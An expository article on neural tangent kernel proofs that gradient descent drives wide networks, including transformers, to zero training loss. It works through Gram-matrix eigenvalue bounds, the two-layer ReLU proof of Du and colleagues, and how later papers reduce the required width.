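# Neural tangent kernel proofs that transformer training converges: smallest-eigenvalue bounds, exponential loss decay, and their limits at finite width and practical learning rates

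## How a Gram matrix controls the speed of training

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network's outputs change as gradient descent trains it. Given two inputs, it returns the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on those inputs with respect to the network's parameters. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Theorists have since used it to prove that gradient descent drives a network's training loss to zero exponentially fast if the network is wide enough. The first proofs covered small fully connected networks, and later ones cover several versions of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

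A proof is needed because the training loss is a non-convex function of the parameters, and general optimisation theory does little to rule out that a method that only moves downhill could get stuck at a poor solution. In practice it usually doesn't. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) starts from a 2016 experiment in which networks reached zero training error even when the true labels were replaced with random ones. Because a guarantee of zero training loss also covers random labels, it cannot by itself guarantee good performance on new data.

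### A network as a function of its parameters

Fix the training data. The network is then a function of its parameters alone, a list $\theta$ of $p$ numbers. Run the network on all $n$ training examples and stack every number it outputs into one vector $u(\theta)$ of length $N$. If each example has a single output, $N = n$; if each has $k$ outputs, $N = nk$. Write $y$ for the vector of targets and $e = u - y$ for the prediction error. The squared loss is

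$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|e\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit as $\eta \to 0$, in which the parameters follow the differential equation $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Taking $k$ small steps of size $\eta$ corresponds to running the flow for a time of about $\eta k$. Most proofs start with gradient flow because it is much easier to analyze, although networks are trained in practice with discrete steps.

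A transformer is a function of the same kind, only longer to write down. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, give a compact formula for one layer. The input is a matrix $X$ with $M$ rows, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and $d$ columns. Three weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each row into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the inner product of every query with every key, rescales it, and applies the softmax function, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token then receives the corresponding weighted average of the values:

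$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_{QK}}}\right) X W_V ,$$

where $d_{QK}$ is the length of a query or key. A residual connection adds the input back, giving $Z = \mathrm{Attn}(X) + X$. The feed-forward part multiplies $Z$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, to every entry, and multiplies by $W_2$; another residual connection adds $Z$ to the result. Last, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps each row to one number for every word in the vocabulary. The parameters $\theta$ are the entries of these six matrices, and a training set of $n$ sequences with a vocabulary of $V$ words has $N = nMV$ outputs. Qin and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real transformers, as earlier convergence analyses had done.

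### The error equation

Let $J$ be the $N \times p$ matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of the $i$-th output with respect to $\theta$. If the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, the outputs move by $J\delta$, to first order. The Gram matrix is

$$K = J J^\top ,$$

an $N \times N$ matrix whose entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$. It is the NTK, evaluated on every pair of training outputs. When $K_{ij}$ is large and positive, a parameter step that raises output $i$ tends to raise output $j$ as well.

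The equation behind all the proofs takes three lines. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is $\nabla L = J^\top e$, so under gradient flow $d\theta/dt = -J^\top e$. The outputs then change at the rate $du/dt = J\, d\theta/dt = -JJ^\top e$. The targets stay put, so $de/dt = du/dt$, and

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K e .$$

This is exact for any network with differentiable outputs, at any width. The $p$ parameters, perhaps billions of them, enter only through $K$. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the gain to working with the outputs instead of the parameters, since the loss is non-convex in the parameters but a convex quadratic in the outputs. However, $J$ depends on $\theta$, so $K$ changes during training, and nearly all the difficulty in the later proofs lies in controlling that change.

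For any vector $v$, $v^\top K v = \|J^\top v\|^2 \ge 0$, so $K$ has no negative eigenvalues. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is zero exactly when there is some combination of outputs that no small parameter change can alter to first order. If the prediction error points entirely in such a direction, the gradient vanishes and training stalls. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) writes $K$ as a sum of one Gram matrix per layer. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so $\lambda_{\min}$ of $K$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}$ of any single layer's matrix, and a lower bound for the most convenient layer is also a lower bound for $K$.

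### From the smallest eigenvalue to a rate

If $K$ does not change, the error equation splits into one independent equation for each eigenvector of $K$, and the component of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

A linear model with two training examples shows what this means. Let the output be $\theta \cdot x$, and choose two inputs that each have squared length 1.05 and whose inner product is 0.95. The gradient of $\theta \cdot x$ with respect to $\theta$ is just $x$, so

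$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.05 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0.1. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to the direction $(1,1)$, the part of the error that the two examples share. The eigenvalue 0.1 belongs to $(1,-1)$, the difference between their errors. The two inputs are only about 25 degrees apart, so any step that moves one prediction moves the other almost as much, and pulling the predictions apart is slow. To shrink a component a hundredfold takes $\ln(100)/\lambda$ units of time: about 2.3 for the shared part and about 46 for the difference. At time 2.3 the difference has lost only a fifth of its size. If both components start at size 1, the loss drops from 1 to about 0.32 over that stretch and then crawls. So $\lambda_{\min}$ governs the tail of the loss curve, and early progress can look far better than the bound.

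On real data the spread is wider. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. (Their loss averages over the examples, so these are eigenvalues of $K/512$.) In their units, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 100 units of time along the top direction, which is nearly a constant function, about 4,300 along the second and about 5,900 along the third. The other 509 directions each take at least as long as the third.

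Now let $K$ move. The squared error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = 2 e^\top \frac{de}{dt} = -2 e^\top K e \le -2\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\|e\|^2 .$$

If $\lambda_{\min}(K(t))$ stays above some fixed $\lambda > 0$ for the whole of training, then

$$\|e(t)\|^2 \le e^{-2\lambda t}\,\|e(0)\|^2 .$$

This is exponential convergence, which optimisation papers call a linear rate. The loss falls by at least a fixed fraction in each unit of time. The argument only needs the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue to stay at or above $\lambda$, so the matrix can change and its eigenvectors can rotate during training.

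The constants in these rates differ between papers, and a difference in convention can be mistaken for a difference in speed. Du and colleagues state the rate as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$, with no factor of 2, because they guarantee only that the smallest eigenvalue stays above half of a reference value $\lambda_0$. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, has $4\lambda_{\min}/n$ in place of $2\lambda_{\min}$ because his loss is the mean of the squared errors.

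### The same fact as an inequality about gradients

There is an older way to put this. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, from 1963, requires that for some $\mu > 0$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge \mu\,(L - L^*),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest value of the loss. In words, the slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show how much follows from it. Every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and gradient descent converges at a linear rate. The function need not be convex and may have many minimisers; their example is $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$, which has a wavy graph and still satisfies the inequality.

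For a network with squared loss the inequality drops out of the Gram matrix. Since $\nabla L = J^\top e$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} e^\top K e \ge \lambda_{\min}(K)\, L .$$

That is the PL inequality with $\mu = \lambda_{\min}$ and zero in place of $L^*$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) build their theory on this version in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. They also prove a partial converse. If $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ at some point, the inequality fails there for some targets $y$. A PL guarantee for arbitrary targets therefore requires a positive smallest eigenvalue. The rank of $K$ cannot exceed the number of parameters, so a network with fewer parameters than training outputs has $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ everywhere. Such a network can still fit particular targets if the error stays out of the null space of $K$, but this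 argument can't show it.

The inequality cannot hold over the entire parameter space of a typical deep network, because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, such networks have points of zero gradient that are not minima. So the proofs ask for it only in a ball around the starting point, and then have to show that training never leaves the ball. A short calculation does this. The parameters travel at speed $\|J^\top e\|$. The size of the error falls at the rate $\|J^\top e\|^2/\|e\|$, which is at least $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\|J^\top e\|$ wherever $\lambda_{\min} \ge \lambda$. Every unit of distance therefore buys a reduction of at least $\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the error, and there is only $\|e(0)\|$ to remove, so

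$$\|\theta(t) - \theta(0)\| \le \frac{\|e(0)\|}{\sqrt{\lambda}} .$$

If the ball's radius is larger than that, the flow stays inside and reaches zero loss. This matches the criterion in Chatterjee's paper. Proofs usually satisfy the criterion by making the network wide, but Chatterjee keeps the width fixed. He assumes that the input vectors are linearly independent (so the input dimension is at least $n$) and picks a special starting point with positive hidden-layer weights.

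### What happens at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks whose weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers, with each layer dividing its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units that feed it. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the network's kernel at the random start, called the empirical kernel, converges to a fixed limiting kernel. This limit depends on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the random draw. They also proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the empirical kernel stays at this limiting kernel for any finite training time. The error equation then has constant coefficients, and its solution is $e(t) = e^{-K_\infty t} e(0)$, where $K_\infty$ is the Gram matrix of the limiting kernel.

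A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a single number as input shows the reason. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey, write it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\, \phi(w_i x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, and its kernel works out to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\phi(w_i x)\phi(w_i x') + a_i^2\, \phi'(w_i x)\phi'(w_i x')\, x x'\Big].$$

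Each entry of the Gram matrix is an average over $m$ independent random units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed value as $m$ grows. Gradient flow changes each weight by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each term in the average also changes little. The output still changes by a finite amount, because each of the $m$ units contributes a change of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ times the prefactor $1/\sqrt{m}$. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. The network's internal representations barely change in this regime, so there is almost no feature learning.

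Jacot and colleagues also proved that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere, provided the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinear function is not a polynomial. So for distinct training inputs of unit length, $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty) > 0$ and the infinitely wide network converges exponentially.

Their theorem takes the layer widths to infinity one after another, covers only finite training times, and requires a smooth nonlinear function, which rules out ReLU. Lee and colleagues removed the first two restrictions. They let all the hidden layers grow together at a common width $m$, assume $\lambda_{\min}(K_\infty) > 0$, and prove that the Gram matrix changes by at most order $1/\sqrt{m}$ over the whole of training. But this bound is asymptotic, so it does not show whether a width of a thousand, or a trillion, is enough for a given data set.

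### What a convergence proof has to show

Du and colleagues answered that question for a two-layer ReLU network and gave an explicit width. The later proofs follow their three-part argument: $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive at the start, it stays positive during training, and the continuous-time result carries over to finite steps.

Whether $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))$ is positive depends on the data, the architecture and the random initial weights. Having at least as many parameters as outputs is necessary but not sufficient. If two training inputs are identical, for example, their rows of $J$ are identical and $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, however large the network. Proofs usually show that the limiting kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ on the data, then find a width at which $K(0)$ is very likely to be close to its limit.

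The error shrinks if the smallest eigenvalue stays positive, the parameters stay near their start if the error shrinks, and the eigenvalue stays positive if the parameters stay near their start. An argument that Zhao calls a bootstrap avoids this circularity by considering the earliest time at which the eigenvalue could fall too far. Let $\lambda_{\min}(K(0)) = \lambda_0$, and suppose the smallest eigenvalue first falls to $\lambda_0/2$ at time $\tau$. Until then it was at least $\lambda_0/2$, so the distance bound above applies and the parameters have moved at most $\|e(0)\|\sqrt{2/\lambda_0}$. The smallest eigenvalue cannot fall by more than the norm of the change in $K$. If $K$ changes by less than $\lambda_0/2$ within that distance, the eigenvalue cannot have reached $\lambda_0/2$, so no such $\tau$ exists. Large width keeps the change in $K$ small. Liu and colleagues bound this change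 using the second derivatives of the outputs, which are of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ for wide networks with a linear output layer. Much of the difference between papers' width requirements comes from how tightly they bound this change.

Gradient descent can diverge if its steps are too large. With a constant Gram matrix and a linear model, one step turns the error $e$ into $(I - \eta K)e$, which multiplies each component by $1 - \eta\lambda$. In the two-example model above, a step size of 0.5 removes the shared error in a single step and shrinks the difference by 5% per step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 90 steps. At a step size of 1.1, the shared error flips sign and grows by 20% every step. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size to less than $2/\lambda_{\max}$, and the smallest limits how fast the error shrinks. The ratio between them determines how many steps training takes. A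 real network is not linear in its parameters, so each step also adds a curvature error of order $\eta^2$, and the proof must show that this error is smaller than the progress the step makes. Proofs usually do this by assuming a small enough $\eta$, often far smaller than anyone would use in practice.

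## A two-layer ReLU network: the complete proof

Du and colleagues, who presented their paper at the ICLR conference in 2019, chose nearly the smallest network for which convergence is still hard to prove. It has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(0,\, w_r\cdot x).$$

Each weight vector $w_r$ starts with $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries. Each output sign $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and never changes, so gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. The $n$ training inputs have length 1, the targets are bounded by a constant, and the loss is the squared loss. The loss is still non-convex in the weights, and it has a kink wherever some $w_r\cdot x_i$ crosses zero.

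### The Gram matrix counts shared activations

Call a unit active on an input $x$ if $w_r\cdot x \ge 0$. The gradient of $f(x)$ with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if the unit is active and zero if it is not. The signs square to one, so the Gram matrix is

$$K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j \times (\text{the share of units active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j).$$

The weights affect $K$ only through which units are active on which inputs, so a weight vector can move without changing $K$ as long as its unit does not switch on or off for any training input, and the proof depends on this property.

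As $m$ grows, the share of units active on both inputs tends to the probability that one random Gaussian vector has a non-negative inner product with both. The vectors that activate on $x_i$ fill a half-space, and so do those that activate on $x_j$. If the inputs are an angle $\theta_{ij}$ apart, the two half-spaces overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta_{ij}$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$. The limiting matrix, in the closed form that *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives, is

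$$K^\infty_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}.$$

Every diagonal entry is $1/2$. Write $\lambda_0$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $K^\infty$.

Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ whenever no two inputs are parallel. For each input $x_i$, let $\phi_i(w)$ equal $x_i$ if $w\cdot x_i\ge 0$ and the zero vector otherwise. For any coefficients $\alpha_i$, $\alpha^\top K^\infty\alpha$ is the average of $\|\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i(w)\|^2$ over random $w$, so it is zero only if the sum is zero for almost every $w$. Each $\phi_i$ is constant except across the hyperplane perpendicular to $x_i$, where it jumps by $x_i$. If no two inputs are parallel, these hyperplanes are all different, so each contains a point that lies on none of the others. Crossing the $i$-th hyperplane at such a point changes the sum by $\alpha_i x_i$. A sum that is zero almost everywhere cannot jump, so $\alpha_i=0$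 for every $i$.

The argument does not limit the number of inputs relative to their dimension. A linear model in $d$ dimensions has a Gram matrix of rank at most $d$, so it cannot fit arbitrary targets on more than $d$ inputs, but the kinks of the ReLU remove this limit. The condition that no two inputs are parallel is slightly stronger than necessary. Two exactly opposite inputs, taken alone, give $\lambda_0=0.5$, because no unit is active on both. But opposite inputs cannot always be allowed. With three pairs of them in the plane, a combination of the six functions with nonzero coefficients cancels, so $\lambda_0=0$.

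### What near-duplicates do to the smallest eigenvalue

For two inputs at angle $\theta$, the limiting matrix has $1/2$ on the diagonal and $h=\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$ off it, so its smallest eigenvalue is $1/2-|h|$.

- At 90 degrees, $h=0$ and $\lambda_0=0.5$.
- At 60 degrees, $h=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ and $\lambda_0\approx0.33$.
- At 10 degrees, $h\approx0.985\times0.472\approx0.465$ and $\lambda_0\approx0.035$.

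In the infinitely wide network, the slowest part of the error takes $\ln(100)/\lambda_0$ units of time to shrink a hundredfold. That is about 9 units at 90 degrees, 14 at 60 degrees and 132 at 10 degrees. At 60 and 10 degrees, the slowest part is the difference between the two errors, as in the linear example of the previous section.

For small angles, $\lambda_0$ is close to $\theta/(2\pi)$, the angle as a fraction of a full turn. The corresponding eigenvalue for a linear model is $1-\cos\theta$, which is about $\theta^2/2$ and much smaller. At one degree, the eigenvalue is about 0.0029 for the ReLU network and 0.00015 for the linear model. The ReLU network's eigenvalue is larger because a small fraction of its units, $\theta/\pi$, are active on only one of the two inputs. Training these units can change one prediction without changing the other.

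A single pair of close inputs makes $\lambda_0$ small even in a large data set, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than that of any $2\times2$ principal submatrix. If a data set contains two photographs 10 degrees apart, $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.035, even if it also contains a million others. This bound holds even if the two have the same label, because $\lambda_0$ depends only on the inputs and the guarantee has to hold for the worst labels. If two inputs are exact copies with the same label, training may still go well, but $\lambda_0=0$ and the theorem gives no guarantee.

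### The theorem and its loop

Let $\delta$ be the probability of an unlucky random start. Du and colleagues prove that if $m$ is at least of order

$$\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ gradient flow satisfies $\|e(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\|e(0)\|^2$ for all times $t$. Neither the rate nor the width depends on how small a loss one wants. In an earlier proof by Li and Liang (2018), for the same kind of network with a different loss, the width grew as the target loss shrank, so no finite width sufficed for zero loss.

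*Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) tracks every constant through the same proof, and the constants below come from it. The proof consists of four estimates, each of which establishes the hypothesis of another.

**Concentration at the start.** Each entry of $K(0)$ is an average of $m$ independent numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and its mean is the matching entry of $K^\infty$. By Hoeffding's inequality, all $n^2$ entries are within about $\sqrt{8\ln(n/\delta)/m}$ of their means. The norm of $K(0)-K^\infty$ is at most $n$ times that bound. Once $m\ge128\,n^2\ln(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$, this norm is at most $\lambda_0/4$, so $\lambda_{\min}(K(0))\ge\tfrac34\lambda_0$.

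**Small movement means few flips.** Suppose no weight vector has moved farther than $R$ from its start. Since $x_i$ has length 1, $w_r\cdot x_i$ has changed by at most $R$, and unit $r$ can have switched on input $i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|<R$. That starting value is a standard Gaussian number, so the probability is at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.8R$. An entry $K_{ij}$ changes only through units that switched on $x_i$ or on $x_j$, so its expected change is at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Add this up over all $n^2$ entries and apply Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $K$ has changed by at most $4n^2R/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta)$ in norm. This is $\lambda_0/4$ if

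$$R=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta\lambda_0}{16\,n^2}.$$

Within that radius, therefore, the smallest eigenvalue stays at or above $\lambda_0/2$.

**A positive eigenvalue means decay.** If $\lambda_{\min}(K)\ge\lambda_0/2$ up to time $t$, the error equation gives $\|e(t)\|^2\le e^{-\lambda_0t}\|e(0)\|^2$.

**Decay means small movement.** Every training example pulls on $w_r$ with a force of at most $|e_i|/\sqrt m$, so $w_r$ moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|e(s)\|$, which is at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,e^{-\lambda_0 s/2}\|e(0)\|$. Integrated over all time, this comes to a total distance of at most

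$$R'=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|e(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

The formula needs the factor 2 because the bound $e^{-\lambda_0s}$ holds for the squared error, which guarantees only $e^{-\lambda_0s/2}$ for the error itself. The final version of Du and colleagues' lemma omits this factor, but including it changes only the constant in the width.

The distance $R'$ that each weight vector needs to move shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, because all $m$ units contribute to the change in output. The distance $R$ that it is allowed to move does not depend on $m$, so $R'<R$ when the network is wide enough.

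Golikov applies the bootstrap from the previous section to the weights instead of the eigenvalue, and considers the first time $t_0$ at which any weight vector reaches distance $R$ from its start. The estimates above hold up to $t_0$, so no weight vector has moved more than $R'$ by then. Since $R'<R$ and the weights move continuously, no weight vector ever reaches distance $R$, and all four estimates hold for all time. The inequality must be strict, because $R'=R$ would not rule out a weight vector reaching distance $R$ at $t_0$.

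The total distance is the integral of the speed over infinite time, and it is finite because the decay is exponential. If the error shrank only like $1/t$, the same bound on the distance would grow without limit.

We still need to bound the initial error. Each initial output has mean zero, because the signs are random, and variance $1/2$. If the targets are at most 1 in absolute value, $\|e(0)\|^2$ is therefore at most $2n$ on average, and at most $2n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Substituting this bound into $R'<R$ and solving for $m$ gives a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$. The flip estimate contributes $n^4$, because $R$ has $n^2$ in its denominator and the required width scales as $1/R^2$. Summing the gradient over $n$ examples contributes another factor of $n$, as does the initial error of size $\sqrt n$.

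The output signs are fixed only for convenience. Du and colleagues also train both layers with gradient flow and get the same rate, with only an extra logarithmic factor in the required width. Training the output weights adds a second Gram matrix, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so the proof can drop it.

### Finite steps

With steps of size $\eta$ in place of continuous time, the theorem has the same width requirement. It asks for $\eta$ of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ at most, and guarantees

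$$\|e(k)\|^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k\|e(0)\|^2$$

after $k$ steps. The proof is an induction on $k$. If the bound holds at every step so far, the weights have moved at most a distance of the same form as $R'$, and the next step has to respect the bound too.

The new difficulty is that a unit may cross its kink in the middle of a step, where the gradient no longer predicts the change in the output. Du and colleagues deal with this by sorting the units separately for each input. Most units start far enough from their kink that no movement within $R$ can switch them, and for these the output changes exactly as the gradient predicts. The remaining units can misbehave, but there are few of them, and each contributes little. Altogether one step multiplies the squared error by at most

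$$1-\eta\lambda_0+(\text{terms of order }\eta n^2R/\delta)+\eta^2n^2 .$$

The middle terms are small because $R$ is small. The last term is the overshoot from taking a finite step. Keeping it to at most a quarter of the progress $\eta\lambda_0$ requires $\eta\le\lambda_0/(4n^2)$.

For $n=100$ and $\lambda_0=0.1$, the theorem's step size is $2.5\times10^{-6}$, and its bound guarantees a hundredfold drop in the loss after about 37 million steps. The trace of $K^\infty$ is $n/2=50$, so its largest eigenvalue is at most 50, and any step size below $2/50=0.04$ would be stable in the infinitely wide network. The theorem's step size is 16,000 times smaller than that.

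The bound is loose because it compares the worst overshoot with the worst progress, although they occur in different directions. An error along the top eigenvector overshoots a lot but also shrinks quickly. According to the thesis *Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021), Wu, Du and Ward fixed this by showing that a step of order $1/\lambda_{\max}$ is safe and that the error then shrinks by a factor $1-1/(c\kappa)$ per step, where $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ and $c$ is a constant. In the example $\kappa$ is at most 500, so the number of steps drops from tens of millions to thousands, times the constant $c$.

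### The width in numbers

For 100 training examples, $\lambda_0=0.1$ and a 10% chance of failure, the required width is $n^6\lambda_0^{-4}\delta^{-3}=10^{12}\cdot10^4\cdot10^3=10^{19}$ hidden units if the constant is 1. Golikov's constant is $2^{13}\cdot9/\pi$, about 23,500, which raises the width to roughly $2\times10^{23}$.

Concentration at initialization needs only about $9\times10^8$ units, a small fraction of the required width. The rest ensures that $K$ changes little during training. In this example, no weight vector may move farther than $R\approx1.6\times10^{-7}$, and the proof tolerates roughly one potential switch for every eight million pairs of a unit and an input. The proof pessimistically assumes that every unit that could switch does, and that all the resulting changes in $K$ combine to lower the smallest eigenvalue.

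The required width also grows faster than the formula's explicit power of $n$, because $\lambda_0$ itself usually falls as examples are added. Among $n$ inputs in the plane, two must lie within $360/n$ degrees of each other, so by the two-input calculation $\lambda_0$ is at most about $1/n$. The required width then grows at least like $n^{10}$. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) states its width bound directly in terms of the separation between inputs. For a smallest separation $s$ and a fixed failure probability, the bound is of order $n^6/s^6$ up to logarithms, so halving $s$ multiplies it by 64.

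Du and colleagues tested the proof's qualitative predictions on 1,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions with random Gaussian labels. Over 100 passes of gradient descent at a fixed step size, wider networks converged faster, switched a smaller share of their activations and moved their weights less. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so this is an easy data set, with $\lambda_0$ near 0.25 by a rough calculation. Even so, the theorem would require a width of order $10^{23}$ at $\delta=0.1$. The experiment supports the mechanism and shows that it appears at widths far below those the proof requires.

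### Cutting the power of n

Since $K$ has rank at most $md$, all such results require $md\ge n$, or a width of at least $n/d$. This left room to reduce the required width from $n^6$ towards $n/d$, and Du and colleagues said they expected a finer analysis to do so.

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept the loop and tightened the probability estimates inside it. In the flip estimate, Du and colleagues bound the norm of the change in $K$ by the sum of the absolute changes of all $n^2$ entries, which is $n^2R$ if each entry changes by about $R$. Song and Yang instead use the square root of the sum of squares, which also bounds the norm and is only $nR$. The weights may then move $n$ times as far, which reduces the required width by a factor of $n^2$. Song and Yang also use the independence of the $m$ units to replace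 the powers of $1/\delta$ with logarithms. Their required width is of order $n^4\ln^3(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^4$, which is about $3\times10^{14}$ in the example, compared with $10^{19}$ from the earlier formula. The theorem needs no new assumption about the data, and the step size and number of steps stay the same.

Getting the width below $n^4$ requires stronger conditions on the inputs. Song and Yang's bound is $n^3\alpha/\lambda_0^4$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the largest possible distance, in norm, between the Gram matrix of a single random unit and the average matrix. This improves on $n^4$ only if $\alpha$ is well below its upper bound of $n$. If every pair of inputs also has an inner product of at most $\theta/\sqrt n$ in absolute value, the width falls to $n^2\alpha(\alpha+\theta^2)/\lambda_0^4$. So the quadratic bound holds when $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are constants,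 meaning the inputs are close to orthogonal. A short calculation gives $\alpha\ge n/(8d)$, so a constant $\alpha$ also requires the input dimension $d$ to grow at least in proportion to $n$.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, bound the number of parameters instead of the number of units. For a smooth activation function such as softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, and inputs drawn at random from the unit sphere, their result requires $md$ of order $n^2$. For ReLU it requires $\sqrt{md}$ of order $n^2/d$, which is a width of order $n^4/d^3$. Both results assume that the number of examples lies between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$.

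That upper limit comes from the way they bound the smallest eigenvalue, which is easiest to see for ReLU. With $\rho=x_i\cdot x_j$, the entries of the limiting matrix expand as

$$K^\infty_{ij}=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{2\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{12\pi}+\dots$$

with no negative coefficients. The matrix made of any one power of $\rho$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\lambda_0$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the $\rho^2$ part alone. That part is the Gram matrix of the products of pairs of input coordinates. There are $d(d+1)/2$ different products, and with more examples than that the bound drops to zero. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that higher powers can take over in that case.

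For 10,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with every constant, every logarithm, $\lambda_0$ and $\delta$ set to 1, the required width is $10^{24}$ in Du and colleagues' proof and $10^{16}$ in Song and Yang's general bound. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduce it to $10^7$ for ReLU and $10^5$ for softplus, while the floor $n/d$ is 10. Their proof also needs far fewer gradient descent steps to reach relative error $\epsilon$, about $(n/d)\ln(1/\epsilon)$ compared with $(n/\lambda_0)^2\ln(1/\epsilon)$ in the earlier proofs. However, this simple form of the result covers only random or similarly generic inputs. For an arbitrary data set, the bound also depends on a condition number of the data, which near-duplicates make large. In their experiments, gradient descent reached zero loss as soon as the parameters outnumbered the examples by a constant factor, which suggests that even their width bound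 is too pessimistic.

Song and Yang proposed a target for ReLU networks, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee, of a width proportional to $n$ up to logarithms and data-dependent quantities such as $\lambda_0$, or better still $md$ proportional to $n$. A similar result was already known for networks with a linear activation. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lowers the required width for very high-dimensional inputs, with a step size of order $\lambda/n^{3/2}$ for well-conditioned data. Its result holds only in the limit of large $n$ and only if the smallest singular value of the data matrix falls no faster than a power of $1/\log n$. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) cites two 2021 papers that, judging by their titles, bring the width below $n^2$. One is on "subquadratic overparameterization" for shallow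 networks, and the other, by Quynh Nguyen, is on deep ReLU networks "with linear widths".

Chatterjee's fixed-width theorem does not require the width to grow with $n$, but its assumption of linearly independent inputs is strong. As he observes, a network with a single hidden unit can already fit any labels on such inputs, because one weight vector can be chosen to give every input whatever activation it needs. He claims no guarantee for the usual case of far more examples than input dimensions. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) removes the nonlinearity instead. The width then only needs to be large enough for the sample covariance of the random initial weights to resemble the covariance of the distribution they came from.

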